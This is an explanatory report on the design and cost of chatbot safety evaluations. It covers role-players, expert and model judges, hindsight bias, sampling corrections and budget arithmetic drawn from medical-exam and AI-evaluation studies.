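The simplest way to let judges know about Martin's £400 is to give them his brief, as the AMIE team did. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests AI agents that operate a computer for different kinds of users, offers some evidence that knowing the user's full need helps. A language model played each user, knowing everything the user needed, and then rated the result. Its ratings separated successes from failures better than those of outside raters, who didn't see the original task. However, the simulated user had also taken part in the conversation, so the study can't show how much of the advantage came from the brief.

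The drawback is *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see something as more predictable once you know it happened. A judge who knows about the £400 may think the chatbot obviously should have asked about it. That is fair in Martin's case, since his first message describes a well-known fraud. It would be less fair to expect the chatbot to ask about the app that lets the caller see his screen. If one in 50 people who send a certain message has such an app, a judge with the brief sees only that person, not the 49 for whom the question would have been odd.

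An evaluator can limit the bias by having judges score each transcript twice. Judges first score whether the chatbot responded sensibly to what it had been told, and they can't change that score later. Then they read the brief and score whether the user ended up safe. A much lower second score suggests that the chatbot answers well but doesn't ask enough questions. The evaluator can also include briefs in which the same opening message is innocent, so that a chatbot gains nothing by interrogating every user.

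Judges may not need the whole pack. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), nine annotators read conversations that began with an ambiguous question and decided whether a real person would have ended the conversation at a given point. They saw the precise question the user could have asked, but not the correct answer. Similarly, a judge could learn that Martin had sent money without seeing the evaluator's list of what a good chatbot should say about it.

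### Notes and recordings

A role-player's notes can supply what went unsaid in the chat, such as that Martin never read the warning. Open questions get more out of people than rating scales do. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), a language model interviewed users right after their chats and converted their answers into scores. The users' own ratings were much more lenient than those scores, and only weakly related to the feelings in their interview answers. A role-player who gives a 4 out of 5 may well have complaints that nobody has asked about.

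Notes can also sway the judge. If the role-player writes that the chatbot was cold, the judge is likely to find it cold too. For this reason, ARIA's designers planned to keep the questionnaires from annotators, and looked at both together only for risks that needed it. In a divided design, judges could read the notes after locking in their first score.

Timestamps recover some of the rest without relying on anyone's memory. Lee and colleagues logged keystrokes, clicks and cursor movements, and published links for replaying the sessions. A log like this would show that Martin replied after three seconds, or that he typed "ive already sent some" and deleted it, but not why. Timing can also unblind judges, so these logs suit comparisons between chatbots better than comparisons with doctors.

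A recording of a spoken consultation preserves tone and movement, and the judges in AMIE's video study caught a mistake that a transcript would have hidden. Medical schools increasingly score OSCEs from recordings, assuming that an examiner watching a video gives the same marks as one in the room. Yeates, Moult and colleagues warn that some research casts doubt on this assumption, for reasons that aren't well understood.

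A study can compare live and recorded judging by having some examiners score a performance as it happens and others score the recording. *eOSCE stations live versus remote evaluation and scores variability*, by Bouzid, Mullaert and colleagues, reports such a comparison for an online exam held at a Paris medical school in June 2021. A gap between the scores is hard to interpret because two examiners in the same room would also disagree, so it would count against the recording only if it were larger than their usual disagreement. Such a study tests what a judge loses by watching a recording, but it can't test what a judge gains by taking part, because the live examiner also watches the consultation without joining in.

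### "Cannot tell" and follow-up conversations

When the context is still missing, judges need a way to say so. Without one, they have to guess, and the guesses look the same as informed answers. ARIA's "unable to determine" shows how much can depend on this. Among the 741 answers to the guardrail question, the share of violations would be

185 ÷ 741 = 25 percent

if every undecided case was harmless, and

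(185 + 111) ÷ 741 = 40 percent

if every one was a violation. Dropping the undecided cases gives 29 percent, which looks precise but assumes that they resemble the rest. An evaluator should publish the range as well.

A tired judge can also use a "cannot tell" option to avoid a hard decision, so judges who choose it should have to write down what information is missing. If several judges write that they don't know how much of the series the user has seen, the evaluator can add that to the scenario pack. If they write that they don't know what the chatbot would have said next, the evaluator can't supply that in a document, so someone has to continue the conversation.

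The main advantage of taking part is the chance to test a suspicion, and a judge who only reads can still do this by requesting a follow-up. In Martin's case, the judge might ask the role-player to return to the saved conversation and type "hes still on the phone, he says hurry".

None of the studies described here tried this with human judges, so how often it would change a verdict is unknown. The results would also need separate reporting, because judges will ask for follow-ups when they already suspect a problem. A chatbot that fails ten of 20 follow-ups doesn't necessarily fail half of its users. In a comparison of two chatbots, both should get the same follow-up message, or the one that attracted more suspicion would face a harder test.

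## What each arrangement costs

Follow-up conversations, second opinions and experts who play the user all use money that could pay for more conversations. For any of the arrangements, the total cost is roughly

*F* + *n* × (*c* + *m* × *j*)

The evaluator pays *F* once to write the scenarios and rubric, train role-players, calibrate judges and set up the chat platform. Each of the *n* conversations then costs *c*, which covers the role-player's time, coordination and model fees. Each conversation has *m* judges, and each reading costs *j*.

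### What people earn

Simulated patients in the US earn roughly $18 to $31 an hour. *Extra Help* (2026), a job advertisement from the University of Illinois College of Medicine at Rockford, lists the lowest rate. Mayo Clinic pays $23.14, and Oregon Health & Science University's *Standardized Patient Model* lists $23.43 to $31.25. Columbia University's *Standardized Patients (SP)* lists $30, with a four-hour minimum. With that minimum, a single 20-minute chat costs $120, but twelve in a row cost $10 each.

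Other rules add costs on top of the hourly wage. According to the University of Toronto's *Standardized Patient User Guide Module 3* (2026), simulated patients there get at least two hours' pay per session, and some projects pay for an hour or more of study at home. They also get full pay if the university cancels a project with less than 24 hours' notice. An evaluator with similar terms would have to pay the role-players even if the new chatbot wasn't ready on the day.

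Experts' pay varies much more. The University of Saskatchewan's *Teaching Activity Codes and Assigned Unit Values* (2025) sets a rate of 140 Canadian dollars an hour for clinical staff who act as examiners in an OSCE. Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI work, offers $150 to $230 an hour in *Disease-Area Clinician* for writing and critiquing rubrics about drugs. Its average across all kinds of experts is $86 an hour, according to Fortune (2026). Weilnhammer and colleagues paid doctors $65 for a session that took a median of 22 minutes, or about $177 an hour. That came to only $4 per rating, but each rating covered a single exchange.

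Pay also varies widely by recruiting platform. In December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed median advertised pay for medicine and nursing roles of $180 an hour on one platform and $37 on another. Recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys and $170 for condensed matter physicists, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

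### The price of one conversation

The figures below are assumptions for a text-based medical test in the US. Experts are paid $180 an hour and the recruiting platform charges a third on top, so an hour of expert time costs $240. Model fees are $3 per million *tokens* of input and $15 per million of output. A token is a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
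|---|---|---|
| One scenario | Two hours to write, one hour for a second expert to review | $720 |
| Role-player, per conversation | 40 minutes at $30 an hour, half of it for the brief, questionnaire and waiting | $20 |
| Coordination, per conversation | Scheduling, and checking the transcript against the brief | $20 |
| One expert reading | 15 minutes | $60 |
| One simulated conversation | 100,000 tokens processed, 5,000 written | $0.40 |
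| One model judge's scores | 132,000 tokens processed, 22,000 written | $0.70 |

The models process far more text than a transcript contains, because they reprocess the whole conversation before each new message, and a judge like SAFE-Teen's processes the transcript once for each of 22 criteria.

With these numbers, and leaving out *F*, 300 conversations would cost:

| Arrangement | Per conversation | 300 conversations |
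|---|---|---|
| Role-player and one expert judge | $100 | $30,000 |
| Role-player and three expert judges | $220 | $66,000 |
| One expert in both jobs | $180 | $54,000 |
| User simulator and one expert judge | $60.40 | $18,120 |
| User simulator and model judge | $1.10 | $330 |

An expert who does both jobs spends 40 minutes on each conversation, including the brief and the scoring, and coordination costs the same $20. Dividing the jobs saves $80 per conversation here, but the saving depends on experts being expensive and reading quickly. The saving disappears if experts earn $36 an hour, about what the cheapest platform advertises for medicine and nursing. If reading a transcript takes 30 minutes instead of 15, the saving disappears at $90 an hour.

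Medical exams give a rough check on these totals. The fee for the US licensing exam Step 2 CS was $1,300 for about 12 encounters, or $108 each. But *Assessment formats in dental medicine*, a 2016 review, puts the cost of an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) at 86 to 181 euros per candidate, so ten stations would cost at most about 18 euros each. Stations are often shorter than 20 minutes, and examiners mark while they watch instead of reading a transcript later. Schools may also leave some staff time out of their figures. According to *A student-initiated objective structured clinical examination as a sustainable cost-effective learning experience*, most of the cost of an OSCE is often pay for simulated patients, examiners, support staff and the person in charge.

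### The work in three real studies

If each reading took 15 minutes, the AMIE study's 954 expert readings would take about 240 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 33 specialists. At the assumed prices, the 318 conversations would cost about $13,000 and the readings about $57,000. Paying the physicians who competed with AMIE would add about $19,000 if each consultation and its paperwork took half an hour.

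Writing 159 new scenarios would cost $114,000, more than all of that together. This is the least certain of these estimates, because the time to write a scenario varies a lot and Tu and colleagues borrowed some of theirs. But the high cost explains why evaluators want to use each scenario many times.

The VERA-MH validation study needed 270 clinician readings. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* reports that the team limited conversations to 20 turns or 4,000 words to keep rating times similar. At 250 words a minute, a 4,000-word conversation takes 16 minutes to read, so 15 minutes is too short for reading and scoring the longest ones.

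SAFE-Teen's 32,555 conversations would have been out of reach for human judges. With three clinicians per conversation and 15 minutes per reading, they would have taken

32,555 × 3 × 0.25 ≈ 24,400 hours

or about a year of full-time work for each of the study's 12 clinicians. The readings would have cost $5.9 million. The assumed model fees come to about $36,000, and even if the real bill was ten times higher, the models would have cost about a sixteenth as much as the clinicians. By the same assumptions, the 106 scenarios cost $76,000 to write, so experts' time may still have been the largest expense.

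### How many judges to pay for

Suppose an evaluator wants to know a chatbot's average score as precisely as possible and has a budget of *B* left after the fixed costs. If *V* is the variance in real quality between conversations and *W* is the variance that judges add, the variance of the average is

(*V* + *W*/*m*) ÷ *n*

The budget pays for *n* = *B* ÷ (*c* + *mj*) conversations, so the variance becomes

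(*V* + *W*/*m*) × (*c* + *mj*) ÷ *B*

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms. Two of them, *Vc* and *Wj*, stay the same however many judges there are. Of the others, *mVj* grows with each extra judge, because the money no longer pays for new conversations, and *Wc*/*m* shrinks as the judges' errors average out. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

*m* = √((*W*/*V*) × (*c*/*j*))

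The doctors in the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues had a reliability of 0.31, so *W*/*V* is 0.69 ÷ 0.31, or about 2.2. With $40 per conversation and $60 per reading,

*m* = √(2.2 × 40/60) ≈ 1.2

An evaluator who has to choose a whole number of judges per conversation should use one and spend the rest of the budget on more conversations. However, using more judges adds only a little to the cost. With one judge each, 300 conversations cost $30,000. With three judges each, about 162 conversations would give the same precision for about $35,600. An evaluator who also wants to measure how far judges agree might be willing to pay the difference.

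Ordinary chats probably vary less than the exchanges those doctors rated, so *V* might be half as large for them. The best number of judges would then rise to about 1.7.

The best number of judges also depends on the cost of a conversation. If live supervision by a physician, as in the Boston clinic study, raised that cost to $300, the best number would be about three, which is how many that study used. If every new conversation needs a new $720 scenario, the best number is about five. Reusing scenarios is cheaper, but extra conversations on the same cases can't show how the chatbot would handle other cases.

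### When one judge is not enough

The formula also assumes that judges' errors average out over many conversations. A judge's severity doesn't if the same few people read everything. Suppose judges' severities have a standard deviation of half a point on a five-point scale, and three judges share 300 conversations equally. The typical error in the chatbot's average from severity alone is

0.5 ÷ √3 ≈ 0.29 points

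and more conversations won't reduce it. If single scores have a standard deviation of one point, ordinary variation between them adds only about 0.06 points. The evaluator should recruit more judges and give each of them fewer transcripts. With three hours of calibration, each extra judge costs $720. This matters less for a comparison of two chatbots, where severity mostly cancels out.

Second opinions are also necessary when the verdict on a single conversation matters. The evaluator can pay one judge to read every conversation and send only the worrying ones to two more judges. If a tenth are sent on, the extra readings add an average of $12 per conversation, compared with $120 if all three judges read every conversation. But this method can't catch a dangerous reply that the first judge missed.

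### Letting experts correct a model judge

Another way to spend less on experts is to have a model judge score every conversation and have experts score a random sample. The sample shows how the model's scores differ from the experts', and the evaluator uses it to correct the overall result:

estimate = experts' average on the sample + *w* × (model's average on everything − model's average on the sample)

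Suppose the experts give the sample an average of 3.6. The model gives the sample 4.0 and the full set 4.2, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly worse conversations than usual. If the weight *w* is 0.49, the estimate is

3.6 + 0.49 × (4.2 − 4.0) ≈ 3.7

If the model scores every conversation half a point too high, both of its averages rise by half a point and the difference between them stays the same. So the correction removes the model's general leniency even if no one knows how large it is.

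The saving depends on *r*, the correlation between the model's scores and the experts'. The best weight is *r* multiplied by the standard deviation of the experts' scores and divided by that of the model's. With this weight, the model's scores account for a share *r*² of the variance in the experts' scores, and only the rest still depends on which conversations the experts happened to read. If the full set is very large, the variance of the estimate is

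(1 − *r*²) × variance of the experts' scores ÷ number of expert readings

The number of expert readings needed for a given precision therefore falls by at most *r*². That limit is about 24 percent at the correlation of 0.49 that Weilnhammer and colleagues found, and would be 49 percent at 0.7 and 81 percent at 0.9.

The weight matters when the correlation is this low. Adding the average gap between experts and model to the model's overall average amounts to using a weight of 1. If the two sets of scores are equally spread out, the result is slightly less precise than ignoring the model, because the model's scores add more error than they remove.

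Having experts read 300 simulated conversations costs $18,120. An evaluator could get the same precision for about $15,860 by running and scoring 1,000 conversations with models and having experts read 246 of them. This cuts expert readings by 18 percent but total cost by only 12 percent. If role-players played the users instead of models, the extra conversations would cost more than the expert readings they replace.

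A better model judge would help, but noise in the experts' scores limits the saving. Even a judge that matched the doctors' shared view perfectly would correlate with a single doctor at about 0.64, so the saving could be at most 41 percent. The 0.49 figure is also a little too high, because it leaves out differences in how harshly the doctors score.

The method works only if experts read a random sample of the conversations. If they read only conversations the model flagged, the correction will be wrong for the rest. An evaluator looking for rare failures can still have experts read a larger share of the flagged conversations, as long as the calculation weights the two groups accordingly. If experts read a random half of the flagged conversations and a random 2 percent of the others, each flagged conversation they read should count twice and each of the others 50 times.

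Each chatbot also needs its own sample of expert readings, because a model judge can be more lenient towards one chatbot than another. For Mock and colleagues' 18 chatbots, 200 readings each would total 3,600, far more than the 90 the study used to check its judge. They would take 900 hours, which is under 4 percent of the time three clinicians would need to read every transcript.

### Distress, delay and new releases

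Pretending to be suicidal for four hours is a strain that an hourly rate doesn't measure. An evaluator can reduce the strain with shorter shifts, a choice of roles and time to talk afterwards, but these raise the price. If a role-player on Columbia's terms holds only two crisis conversations in a four-hour session, each costs $60 in wages instead of $10. Higher pay doesn't make the work less upsetting, so there is a good case for using a user simulator in the most distressing scenarios even when the budget would cover actors. Judges also have fewer transcripts to read if they are given a random sample.

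Recruitment can take longer than the test itself. Columbia University interviews new simulated patients twice a year and normally books them two to three months ahead. On its *Standardized Patient (SP) Request Form*, Stanford School of Medicine asks for at least 12 weeks' notice and turns down events outside Stanford. Finding judges can also be slow. More than 100 people applied to work on SAFE-Teen. The team interviewed 19 and hired seven after a paid trial. Another five clinicians joined through earlier collaborations.

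An existing panel can read transcripts quickly. Some of Mercor's contractors work about ten hours a week, according to Fortune, and ten people with similar hours could read 300 transcripts in a week. A developer who tests often should therefore keep a trained panel instead of recruiting a new one each time.

User simulators are available immediately, but someone has to check that they stay in character. In *Conversational AI for Virtual Standardized Patients using a Speech-to-Speech LLM* (Emerson, Evanini and colleagues, 2026), 20 medical students interviewed a patient played by a voice model. Its instructions repeatedly forbade it, partly in capitals, to act as a doctor or assistant, but when students paused, it still sometimes started asking about their symptoms. It also gave facts that students hadn't asked for. Paying a layperson $30 an hour to spend five minutes checking each transcript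 for such mistakes would cost $2.50 per transcript, more than twice the assumed model fees.

The difference in cost between people and models grows when a developer repeats the test. Suppose a company releases a new version every month and tests each one with 300 conversations. Role-players with one expert judge per conversation would cost $360,000 a year. Using models for both roles would cost about $4,000, or $76,000 if experts also read 100 conversations per release to check the model judge. Most of the $76,000 is expert pay, but it covers all 12 versions, while the same money would pay for role-players and expert judges on only two or three versions.

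Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that developers can tune models to a fixed set of questions, deliberately or not, so scores on repeated scenarios may rise without the chatbot becoming safer for real users. Replacing 20 of 100 scenarios for each monthly release would cost about $173,000 a year, more than twice the combined cost of the models and expert readings.
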